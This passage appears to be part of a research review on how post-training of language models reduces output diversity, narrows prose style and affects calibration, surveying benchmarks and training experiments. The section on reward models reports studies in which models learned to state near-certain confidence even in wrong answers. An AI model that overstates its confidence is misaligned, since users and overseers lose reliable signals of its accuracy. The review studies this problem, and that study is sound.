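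The advantage of the OLMo-3 reasoning models does not clearly depend on size. Between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, their tax rises slightly when measured by the ratio, from 0.54 to 0.63, but falls slightly when measured by the difference in surprisal between author and model, from 0.43 to 0.38 nats. These models also had no opportunity to reason during the test, because each continuation was one sentence long and came directly after the story. The results therefore concern the effect of reasoning training on prose, and a model that planned a passage first might write quite differently.

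Less surprising prose does not necessarily make a story worse, since random words are very surprising and make terrible fiction. Sui scored passages with a model trained on expert judgments of creative writing and found that more surprising sentences tended to receive higher scores, but the rank correlation averaged only 0.07 for human authors' text and 0.11 for the models'. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in rank. For the human authors' sentences in *The New Yorker*, the most polished prose in the study, the correlation was 0.02. The loss of surprise is a real change in the distribution, but these correlations are too weak to treat it as a loss of quality.

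### A contest between poems

People can judge originality more directly. Besides running the random-number and game tests described in the previous section, West and Potts asked three 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems on everyday topics. The models were the base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's aligned version and the full Tulu version.

Human judges compared poems on coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Each of the 12 contests covered one topic and one criterion, with 60 pairwise comparisons among 15 poems, five from each model. West and Potts then ranked the poems with a variant of the formula that RLHF uses to turn preferences into reward scores.

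| Contests won, out of four | Originality | Pleasantness | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's aligned model | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average, so the winner of any one contest is uncertain. Still, if the three models had been equally original, the base model would have had a 1 in 81 chance of winning all four originality contests. A contest decided by the single best poem also favours a model whose poems vary widely in quality, so the base model may have won without being more original on average. West and Potts chose this format because people tend to judge art by its best examples.

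The poems printed in the paper show the narrowing. All five of Meta's poems about sleep begin with the word "Softly", and four continue with "darkness". Three of its five coffee poems open with the same line about a rich aroma, and the other two share a different first line. Four of the five Tulu poems about sleep begin with "In". The base model's poems about sleep have five different openings.

Across the contests, a poem's preference rank correlated with its pleasantness rank (0.34 on average) but hardly at all with its originality rank (−0.08). The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, although one of them won a preference contest. If the raters who supply data for RLHF have similar tastes, the reward model will learn to reward pleasantness but not originality, however large it is.

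West and Potts judged only the 70-billion-parameter models because the 8-billion ones were much worse at the task, so the contest cannot show whether the loss of originality grows or shrinks with model size. It does show that models with 70 billion parameters still lost originality under two different recipes.

A line that seems original to contest judges may closely paraphrase something in the training data. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, measured how much a model's text differs in meaning from the most similar passage in its pretraining data. They used the SmolLM models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, whose training data is public. Alignment made the models' text more novel by this measure. The finding is compatible with the poetry results, because a model can give everyone the same answer even if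 that answer appears nowhere in its training data. The domain-specific tests covered maths, factual questions and rewriting, so they do not show that alignment makes small models write more original stories.

### Grammar and register

Linguists can describe style by counting features of the text, without using judges or a model's probabilities. In the 1980s Douglas Biber counted 67 grammatical and lexical features across many kinds of English text and found that they vary together. Stories, for example, tend to have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while contracts have few of either. He grouped the features into six dimensions. One runs from "involved" language, with many second-person pronouns, present-tense verbs and verbs such as "believe", to dense informational prose. Another measures how narrative a text is.

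In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) applied this method to 16 models. They had each model continue the first 500 words of texts from a corpus of contemporary British English, then compared the continuations with what the human authors wrote next. The base models continued the text without instructions, while the aligned models were first told to continue "in the same manner and style" for at least five thousand words.

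Human writers also change style within a text, so the researchers used the difference between its two parts as a baseline. For each dimension, a model's score is

average difference between author and model / standard error of the difference between the human halves

The overall score treats the six dimensions as a vector and takes its length, √(b₁² + … + b₆²). The scores are useful for comparing models on this set of texts, but a score of 40 does not mean that a model's style differs by forty times the normal variation in human style, because a standard error gets smaller as the number of texts grows.

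The 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 scored best overall in English, with an average shift comparable to that between the two halves of the human texts. OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 also did very well, especially on the dimension that separates references to the immediate situation from explicit ones. Nearly every other model moved too far towards explicit reference on this dimension. Most models also made texts more informational and less abstract, but reproduced the narrative dimension fairly well. Milička and colleagues note that the advantage of base models agrees with an earlier study by Reinhart and colleagues, who catalogued individual words and constructions that models overuse.

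Llama 3.1 405B is far larger than the models in the story and poetry comparisons, so its aligned version tests the claim that large models escape the costs of alignment. On many texts, the aligned version stayed fairly close to the base model. On others, it failed completely despite its size, and these continuations had almost the same style, extremely informational and unusually persuasive, whatever the original text was like. This may be a failure to follow the instruction rather than a general drift in style, because a drift would normally preserve some of the differences between the texts.

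A model can also lose stylistic range without any average shift. For example, if a chatty letter scores 20 on the involved dimension and a legal notice scores −20, a model that writes both in the same neutral style, at 0, has an average shift of zero because the two changes cancel out. A better test of range would compare the spread of the human texts with that of the continuations along each dimension.

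Milička and colleagues compared individual texts from two versions of GPT-3.5, one that continues text and one tuned for chat. The shift in the first two dimensions was mainly in fiction, including humour, mystery and romance, while news and academic texts hardly changed. Both versions had been through RLHF, so the comparison shows only the effect of the additional chat tuning.

A prompt can also shift style. Giving GPT-3.5 the long instructions that OpenAI used in ChatGPT changed its writing considerably, making it more like GPT-4's than like GPT-3.5's with a short prompt. Changing the sampling temperature had no consistent effect. Part of the assistant style that many users complain about therefore comes from the role the models are asked to play, and an aligned model may be able to write in other styles outside that role.

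The benchmark includes Llama at only one size, so it cannot show a trend with size for base and aligned pairs. Milička and colleagues observe that newer or larger models do not necessarily imitate human style better. But the companies behind most of these models do not disclose their sizes, so this is only weak evidence against an improvement with scale.

### Varied sentences in similar stories

Larger aligned models told a narrower range of stories in the test on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, but in Sui's tests the alignment tax on next-sentence entropy shrank as models grew. These findings can both be right, because Sui's models continued stories in which a human author had already settled the setting, characters and genre. They had no opportunity to open story after story with the same character, as a model can when it writes the whole story itself.

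The wording of a story also carries far more information than the choice of plot. A sentence in Sui's *New Yorker* sample has about 22 tokens. At 0.91 nats per token, the smallest aligned OLMo-2 model has an entropy of about 29 bits over the wording of one sentence, and the largest, at 0.97 nats, has about 31 bits. If the small model chose evenly among eight plots and the large one between two (both numbers are invented), the choice of plot would account for 3 bits in the small model and 1 bit in the large one. Over a story of 100 sentences, the small model's total entropy would be about 2,900 bits and the large model's about 3,100. The large model would be less predictable per sentence and in total, but it would use a quarter as many plots. Readers would notice the repeated plots immediately, but the repetition would barely affect a measure averaged over tokens.

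A long passage by a human author may also move an aligned model away from its default style. Sui gave the models only the story, with no chat template or instruction, so the input was much more like pretraining data than post-training data. If larger models are better at inferring a style from preceding text, they could return more fully to the behaviour of their base models. This would fit the tests in which large aligned models produced more variety when their earlier answers were included in the context, but nobody has measured the effect by varying the length of the human passage.

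The trends may also differ because they come from different models. Stories became less varied with model size in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, while the loss of next-sentence entropy from alignment shrank with size in OLMo and Gemma. Llama is the only overlap, and its results favour the idea that the measures capture different things. Alignment did not reduce next-sentence entropy in Llama with 8 billion parameters, yet in the test with an open prompt, aligned Llama models of every size told less varied stories than their base models. Giving the same open prompt to the OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters would show whether the two trends can go in opposite directions within one family.

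A writer who pastes in half a draft and asks for the next paragraph may lose little by using a large aligned model. If the writer instead asks the same model for a story without providing a draft, the result is more likely to be one that other people have already received.

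## Experiments that change the training and observe the loss

Comparisons of released models show how much a model lost, but not which part of its training was responsible. Experiments on separate training stages partly identify the cause. Much of the lost variety seems to come from narrow example data, and reward models that score confident wording highly can push a model's stated confidence close to certainty. These experiments don't show that either cause has a stronger effect in larger models, because none of the models trained or compared has more than 8 billion parameters.

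### Three training lines from one base model

The developer of the open Olmo 3 family published checkpoints from the end of every post-training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used these releases to compare a base model and twelve descendants, each with 7 billion parameters.

The descendants belong to three lines. Think models learn to reason before they answer. They go through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions written by the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO and reinforcement learning. Instruct models, which are ordinary assistants, start from the Think model after SFT and go through a second round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, then their own DPO and reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

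Each model answered every prompt 16 times at temperature 0.6, on 15 tasks that include stories, summaries, maths, code and contested topics. The main diversity measure is the average distance between pairs of answers, with the meaning of each answer represented as a list of numbers. The Vendi score converts the same distances into an effective number of different answers. The other two measures track the variety of word sequences and how far the answers contradict one another. For the Think models, Karouzos and colleagues measured only the final answers, not the reasoning before them.

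The table shows how much of the base model's diversity, by the main measure, remained after each stage. The single-task rows are calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Think: SFT → DPO → RL | Instruct: SFT → DPO → RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | 38% → 34% → 38% | 62% → 39% → 34% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 44% → 38% → 37% | 51% → 42% → 37% |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 25% → 22% → 22% | 35% → 24% → 22% |
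| News summaries (XSum) | 20% → 14% → 20% | 63% → 18% → 18% |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 34% → 21% → 21% | 93% → 45% → 33% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 35% → 30% → 30% | 61% → 82% → 45% |

In the Think line, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity and the later stages changed little. DPO removed 23 percentage points in the Instruct line but only 4 in the Think line, probably because the Think model had little diversity left. Even so, the Instruct model was already 38 points below the base model before DPO. For stories and contested topics, where variety matters most, SFT accounts for most of the loss in both lines. DPO reduced diversity most on tasks such as summaries, where the Instruct model had kept much of its variety until then.

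The second round of SFT increased diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the broader data and advise developers against relying on one or two teacher models. Their explanation is plausible, but the two rounds also differed in subject matter, in whether the examples included reasoning, and in the model they started from, so the study can't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. They also describe the Think model's greater loss of diversity at SFT as uniform across all 15 tasks, but on two of them, IFEval and WildBench, the Instruct model was less diverse after SFT.

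The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they had also improved very little, so this result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harmless without SFT. They solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. When another language model judged their stories against the base model's, theirs won only about half the time. Reinforcement learning can sharply reduce a model's diversity where it has a strong effect. On GSM8K, it cut the Instruct model's diversity from 82% of the base level to 45%.

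### Better answers or fewer answers

Some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, 83% of the drop in diversity remained. On maths, 57% to 64% remained, compared with 38% on one programming test and less than 10% on another. Post-training therefore reduces the diversity of correct answers, but by very different amounts on different tasks.

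There is no such check for stories, but the same kind of contest shows that their quality improved greatly, with the final Think and Instruct models beating the base model in more than 97% of comparisons. The effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6, but their wording became more varied. The Think model's score on the word-sequence measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so counting only repeated phrases would suggest that post-training had increased diversity.

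The Think models might also give uniform answers because they reason first. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task, and their scores support this on 12 of the 15 tasks. But on the three summarisation tasks, the final model's diversity roughly doubled, and on one of them it returned to 91% of the base level. Summary quality fell badly, so much of the recovered variety may come from poor summaries. For the other 12 tasks, this is good evidence that the narrowing comes from what the model learned rather than from reasoning before it answers.

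### Closer fit and less variety

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* suggests why SFT narrows a model's output, and why it might do so more in larger models. Post-training examples teach a model how to answer well and also which subjects, characters and settings to choose. If the examples cover few of these, so will a model that reproduces them accurately.

Suppose a base model spreads its stories evenly over 64 subjects, an entropy of 6 bits, and the post-training examples are spread evenly over only four of them, an entropy of 2 bits. An equal mixture of the two distributions has an entropy of 4.8 bits, and a mixture with nine-tenths of its weight on the examples has 2.8 bits. The loss on the choice of subject falls from 6 bits for the base model to 2.9 bits for the first mixture and 2.1 bits for the second. Minimising the loss therefore narrows the model's choice of subjects,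 even though nobody asked for that.

To test the link, the researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters, then applied SFT with varying settings, training lengths and numbers of examples. The models that assigned higher probability to unseen post-training examples generated less varied stories. Adding post-training examples also reduced variety. This is consistent with the recovery in Olmo 3, because the extra examples here came from the same mixture, while Olmo's second round used different data.

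A correlation between fit and variety could have other causes, such as a higher learning rate changing both, so a second experiment varied the data directly. The researchers trained 2.5-billion-parameter models on sets of about 200,000 simple stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics, and on other sets written in the voices of 8, 12 or 23 kinds of narrator. The number of examples and the training method stayed the same. After standard SFT, models trained on more varied stories wrote more varied stories. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a lack of variety in the training data reduces variety in the output.

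The effect of size is much less certain. Variety declines with size among the released Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, and closer fit could explain this, because larger models can fit a dataset more closely. But the researchers' own models do not show the decline. After standard SFT, their stories had entropies of 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88 bits from the smallest model to the largest. The 2.5-billion-parameter model was no less varied than the 0.6-billion one, although it should have fitted the examples best. Closer fit may reduce variety among models of one size without explaining differences between sizes, or these three models may be too small and too close in size to show the trend.

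### Keeping the base model's range of subjects

If SFT changes both how a model answers and what it chooses to write about, a developer might try to change only the former. The researchers describe an answer as the result of two steps:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ R(z | prompt) · Q(answer | prompt, z)

Here z is a short description of the content, and the sum is over all possible descriptions. R is how the model chooses the content, and Q is how it writes the answer once the content is chosen. The method, annotation-anchored training, aims to keep the R learned in pretraining and take Q from post-training.

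1. Before pretraining, another language model labels each passage of the training text with tags such as its topic, location and the people it mentions.
2. The new model pretrains on the tags and the text together, with each passage's tags placed before it. It learns to predict a wide range of tags as well as the text that fits them.
3. In post-training, each example consists of a prompt, tags for the answer and the answer itself. The loss covers the answer but omits the tags, so the examples do not directly teach the model which tags to choose. (In 0.3% of examples, the loss includes the names of the tags but not their values, to keep the format stable.)
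4. When someone uses the model, it first generates tags and then an answer that follows them. The user sees only the answer.

The table gives the results for stories in bits of entropy, calculated from the published values. Each loss is relative to the model's own base model. The last column shows how much of the gap between standard SFT and the standard base model the new method closed.

| Parameters | Loss with standard SFT | Loss with anchored training | Share of the gap closed |
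|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.38 | 0.64 | 73% |
| 1B | 1.83 | 0.60 | 56% |
| 2.5B | 1.68 | −0.03 | 85% |

At 2.5 billion parameters, the anchored model's output was as varied as its base model's. Average accuracy on nine tests of reasoning and knowledge was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for standard SFT. The method also made models less sensitive to narrow data. With the sets of simple stories, the number of narrators in the training data barely affected the variety of narrators in the output.

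The variety depends on the tags. When the researchers made the anchored models answer without them, entropy fell to 6.26, 6.48 and 7.01 bits, about as low as after standard SFT. The tags also have to be present during pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with them only in post-training reached 7.06 bits, compared with 7.67 for the full method.

The story results probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. The researchers used the same Qwen3 model to write the training tags, label the finished stories and judge their quality, and the tags and labels describe some of the same things, including location. The gain does not depend entirely on the labels, though, because diversity also improved on three sets of dialogue prompts, where the researchers measured the distance between answers instead. A bigger obstacle to adoption is that the method starts in pretraining, so a developer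 cannot apply it in full to an existing base model. Tagging the corpus took about three days on a machine with eight GPUs, longer than the two days needed to pretrain the largest model in the study. The tags can be reused for models of any size, but frontier models train on far more text, so there would be more to tag.

### Calibration after SFT and after DPO

SFT reduced diversity the most in Olmo 3, but it seems to harm calibration much less. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one after SFT, and one after SFT and DPO. When the models answered in full sentences, the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

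This fits their theory that training with a next-token loss preserves calibration. It is also compatible with the results on diversity, because an SFT model can learn to tell only a few kinds of story and still be right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident in a fact. But the Mistral comparison covers only one series of training stages at one model size. The DPO stage also changed both the data and the objective, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

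Whether SFT preserves calibration may also depend on how long developers train the model. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that image classifiers are often overconfident even though developers train them with a proper loss. They attribute this to developers training a classifier for as long as its accuracy improves, even if its loss on unseen data is rising, whereas language model developers usually stop before the loss rises. By the same reasoning, SFT that repeats a small dataset too many times could make a language model overconfident even without preference training.

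### Reward models that favour confident answers

The confidence a model states in words or numbers has its own source of error. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models score an answer higher just because it claims more confidence. They used about 3,000 pairs of answers, each with a better answer and one that should be rejected. They added a line to every answer with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3).

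The table, calculated from the published counts, shows how often each model gave the higher score to the option named in the column. Tulu 2 is a DPO model, and it can also serve as a reward model because DPO training implicitly assigns scores to answers.

| Model | Rejected answer, no confidence stated | Rejected answer with high rather than low confidence | Confident rejected answer over unconfident better one |
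|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B | 8% | 87% | 59% |
| OpenRLHF's Llama 3 reward model, 8B | 17% | 94% | 52% |
| Tulu 2 after DPO, 7B | 25% | 59% | 36% |

When neither answer stated a confidence, ArmoRM scored the worse answer higher in 8% of pairs. This rose to 59% when the worse answer stated high confidence and the better one low confidence. The bias was much weaker in Tulu 2. Some of the worse answers are only less helpful, not factually wrong, but a reward model that had learned to reward honest confidence should still have scored most of them higher with low stated confidence than with high.

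A bias in the reward model matters only if training passes it on to the assistant. Leng and colleagues trained two assistants, based on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested their stated confidence on six sets of questions, each with and without reasoning. They write that calibration was worse after ordinary RLHF than after SFT alone. For Llama, however, ECE was lower after RLHF in 9 of the 12 comparisons. Most of that drop came from higher accuracy, which lowers the maximum possible ECE. The next table therefore gives ECE as a share of that maximum, averaged over the 12 tests.

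| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| RLHF with questions about confidence | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a corrected reward model | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Most of the overconfidence was already present after SFT, and ordinary RLHF added little. The RLHF prompts did not include a request for the model to state its confidence, so the reward model had few chances to reward high stated confidence. In the third row, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included that request, and after training the Llama model stated almost complete confidence in all its answers, including the wrong ones.

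For the last row, Leng and colleagues first trained the reward model further to give higher scores to high confidence on good answers and to low confidence on rejected ones. The share of rejected answers on which Llama's reward model scored high confidence above low fell from 94% to 38%. They then repeated the RLHF run with the same prompts. Only the reward model differed, so the drop from 0.98 to 0.71 is strong evidence that its bias causes overconfidence when training includes requests for confidence scores.

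Training with the corrected reward model mainly taught Llama to state lower confidence, and made it little better at recognising its own mistakes. After this training, the chance that a right answer received a higher stated confidence than a wrong one averaged 0.56, the same as after SFT and only slightly better than guessing.

### The distance to frontier models

The Mistral comparison, the reward-model experiments and the Olmo 3 study all used models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Only the training runs in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* covered several sizes, and the largest model had 2.5 billion parameters. The paper set out to explain a decline in story variety that appears in models with up to 72 billion parameters, almost thirty times as many.

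A larger reward model might reduce overconfidence by recognising more wrong answers and penalising confidence in them, or increase it by learning the preference for confident wording in its training data more accurately. Frontier developers may also use much more reinforcement learning than the runs described here, so a stage that had little effect in Olmo 3 could have a large effect in their models.

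Testing the tight-fit explanation at larger sizes would be easier than testing anchored training, because it would not require new pretraining. Researchers could fine-tune the public Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same SFT data and measure how closely each model fits the data and how varied its stories are. If larger models fit the data better and produced less varied stories, but models with the same fit were equally varied at every size, closer fit would account for the trend. If larger models were less varied even at the same fit, size would have to reduce variety in some other way.

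## What is measured on deployed frontier assistants

The most used assistants are probably much larger than the models in those training experiments. Because their base versions are private, researchers can only compare them with people, older releases and smaller models from the same company. If a large assistant gives less varied answers than a small one from the same release, it may have lost more variety in post-training, or its base model may have been less varied.

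Researchers have measured the variety of current assistants' answers many times, but calibration data is scarce and studies of the assistants' prose mostly count words.

### Ten answers to the same prompt

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 assistants from 2024 and early 2025 each prompt ten times. They wrote 100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle", and took 1,000 more from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as a new answer.

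To apply this rule automatically, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by hand and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. Their program compares each new answer with one from each existing class and starts a new class if the classifier finds no match. The distinct score is the number of classes after ten answers.

They also calculate a utility score, which takes quality into account. A reward model rates each answer from 1 to 10, and a repeated answer earns nothing:

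utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p¹⁰) · Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · (quality of answer i if it is new, otherwise 0)

The researchers set p, the chance that the user asks for another answer, to 0.8. An assistant that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score about 2.2 out of 10.

| Family, from smallest to largest | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | 5.66 → 3.25 → 3.03 | 4.63 → 3.93 → 3.77 |
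| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B) | 6.74 → 5.10 → 5.24 → 2.49 → 3.20 | 2.81 → 3.24 → 3.76 → 2.87 → 3.39 |
| Gemini 2.0 (Flash-Lite, Flash, Pro) | 2.83 → 2.81 → 2.25 | 3.20 → 3.17 → 2.64 |
| GPT-4o (mini, full) | 2.65 → 2.88 | 3.11 → 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 (Haiku, Sonnet) | 1.94 → 1.76 | 2.50 → 2.36 |

In the open families, the larger models repeat themselves far more. However, the Llama row mixes three releases, and the 70-billion-parameter model is Llama 3.3, so its low score may come from a newer training recipe. The two Llama 3.1 models give the cleanest comparison, with the distinct score falling from 5.24 at 8 billion parameters to 3.20 at 405 billion.

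The closed assistants show no consistent order. GPT-4o is slightly more varied than its mini version, and the older Claude 3 Opus, at 2.04, is slightly more varied than either Claude 3.5 model.

Much of the smallest Llama's variety is of little use. It gives more distinct answers than any of the other 19 models, but its utility is below that of the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which gives fewer but better ones. In Gemma 2, however, the smallest model has both the highest utility and the largest number of distinct answers. The larger Gemmas gave better answers, but not enough to make up for their repetition, at least for a user as patient as the formula assumes. The reward model that rates the answers is built on Gemma 2, so it could favour the Gemma family, but it would not obviously favour the smallest Gemma.

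Scores near 2 are hard to interpret because the classifier agreed with human labels on only 79% of the held-out pairs. If it mistook equivalent answers for different ones 21% of the time, independently in each comparison, ten answers with the same meaning would form about two classes on average. The Claude models may therefore be close to the lowest score the test can give. NoveltyBench's public leaderboard lists every distinct score exactly 1.00 higher than the paper does, without explanation, but the order of the models and the differences between them are the same. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) uses a newer version of the protocol, in which a large language model, rather than the classifier, groups the answers.

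Eight of the researchers answered the 100 handwritten prompts to provide a human comparison. When asked to name a dappled-grey filly, they proposed Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. The paper prints five answers from GPT-4o: Silver Mist, Silvermist (twice), Luna Cascade and Luna Mist. With eight attempts each, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro all gave fewer distinct answers than the eight people. These people work or study at one institution, so they are probably less varied than the public.

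Millions of people now put the same questions to one assistant, so a group of people is a more relevant comparison than a single person. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single person who answered the same question eight times would also repeat himself.

Results for newer models are not clearly different. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the older GPT-4o-mini on the prompts from real users. None was consistently the most diverse. The five covered a similar range of answers to 18 open models, but their answers were longer, better and less often unique.

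### Similar answers from different companies

A user who wants different suggestions may not gain much by switching to another company's assistant. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended questions. They represented the meaning of each answer as a vector and measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.

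For 79% of the combinations of model and question, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

These similarities are hard to judge without knowing how similar varied answers would be. Randomly paired answers to different questions had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but those answers don't share a subject. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked for a fairer comparison in the original data. They found that pairs of answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", had a median similarity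 of 0.70 to 0.72.

Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how they identified different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% for all pairs of answers to one question, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Pairs in general are thus two to three times as likely to pass the threshold as pairs with different ideas. The answers do repeat ideas, but much of their high similarity comes from answering the same question. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that random pairs only indicate the scale and are not a matched baseline.

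Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer assistants from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, compared with 90.2% in the original data. Some of the remaining variety came from five models that often offered several metaphors instead of one. Among answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Across all twelve, the average similarity between answers from the same assistant was 0.805, about the same as in the older models, although the prompts differed.

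It is unknown whether people would do better on these prompts. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of people might also choose that metaphor often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot on a crowdsourcing site to find out, but did not use the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

*Artificial Hivemind* also suggests a possible cause. The researchers had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with reward models' scores. The scores matched the human averages less closely for answers that people considered about equally good. Because RLHF can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in probability, a reward model that scores equally good answers differently would reduce variety without improving quality.

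### One-word answers from current assistants

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) avoids having to measure similarity between texts by limiting each answer to one word and counting exact matches. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only", eight times each. The models range from GPT-3.5 to assistants released in September 2026, and most of the answers date from that month and early October.

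Oak made up 95% of the trees the models named, and hammer made up 95% of the tools. When told only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that avoid the most common answer tend to choose the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

For 20 of the categories, psychologists have recorded which example people name first. In 18 of these, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's. Only 31% of people named an oak. The main exception was countries, because the people were American and two-thirds of them named the United States.

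The human data comes from students who, around 2004, listed as many examples as they could, so the procedures do not match exactly. Each model also answered eight times, but the difference remained when Parikh gave each model one vote. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was then 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the people.

The census has two measures for each model. The first is the share of its answers that differ from each other, which the table below shows as the number of different answers in eight attempts. The second is surprisal, the average of −log₂ p, where p is an answer's share of all other models' answers, with a small correction for answers that no other model gave. An answer that makes up half of the other models' answers has a surprisal of 1 bit. A low average means that the model tends to give the same answers as other models.

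The table shows ten recent releases that include models of different sizes. The developers of the closed models do not publish parameter counts, so the table orders those models by product tier.

| Release, from smaller to larger | Different answers in eight | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 1.8 → 1.4 → 1.2 | 1.54 → 1.35 → 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 (mini, full) | 2.2 → 1.7 | 1.54 → 1.39 |
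| gpt-oss (20B, 120B) | 2.6 → 1.7 | 1.88 → 1.32 |
| Nemotron 3 (30B, 120B, 550B) | 2.8 → 2.1 → 1.7 | 2.09 → 1.38 → 1.25 |
| Qwen3.8 (27B, 2.4T) | 2.1 → 1.6 | 1.57 → 1.20 |
| Qwen3.5 (9B, 27B, 122B) | 1.9 → 1.7 → 1.8 | 1.45 → 1.28 → 1.35 |
| DeepSeek V4 (Flash, Pro) | 2.6 → 2.4 | 1.89 → 1.81 |
| GLM-5.3 (Flash, full) | 1.9 → 1.9 | 1.51 → 1.39 |
| Granite 4.2 (8B, 30B) | 2.1 → 2.2 | 1.72 → 1.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 (Flash-Lite, Pro) | 1.4 → 1.7 | 1.24 → 1.34 |

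The largest model gave fewer different answers than the smallest in seven of the ten releases, and its answers were more conventional in nine. Many of the differences are small. For surprisal, the 90% confidence intervals of the smallest and largest models are clearly separate only in Claude 4.5, gpt-oss and Nemotron 3. The order is reversed in Gemini 3.1 and in some older pairs. GPT-4o gave a slightly larger number of different answers than GPT-4o-mini, as it did on NoveltyBench, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

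Size may not be the cause even where the trend is clear. Parikh used each service's default settings. Of the 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on, and average surprisal across the 25 rose from 1.54 bits with reasoning to 2.10 bits without it. If large models reason more by default than small ones, part of the difference in the table comes from reasoning. Many services also ignore the temperature a user requests, including those for every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5, so outsiders cannot be sure that two models were sampled the same way.

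Training can affect the variety of answers much more than model size does. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same base model but trained V3.2 further. V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in 7. Their surprisals are 1.61 and 3.23 bits, a bigger difference than between any two sizes in the table. A large assistant can evidently give varied answers, although some of V3.2's variety disappears when it always chooses its most likely answer.

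Newer assistants are not consistently more conventional than older ones. Parikh finds that surprisal declines across releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen, but he finds no overall trend once he separates small models from flagships. Claude became more conventional up to Opus 4.5, the most conventional model in the census at 1.00 bit. Some later versions are less conventional, including Fable 5 (1.76 bits) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98 bits), but Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are more conventional again.

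A model can also give unusual answers without giving varied ones. When asked for a cheese, Fable 5 gave gouda eight times out of eight, while most models give cheddar. This would suit a user who wanted something other than cheddar, but many users asking the same question would get the same answer.

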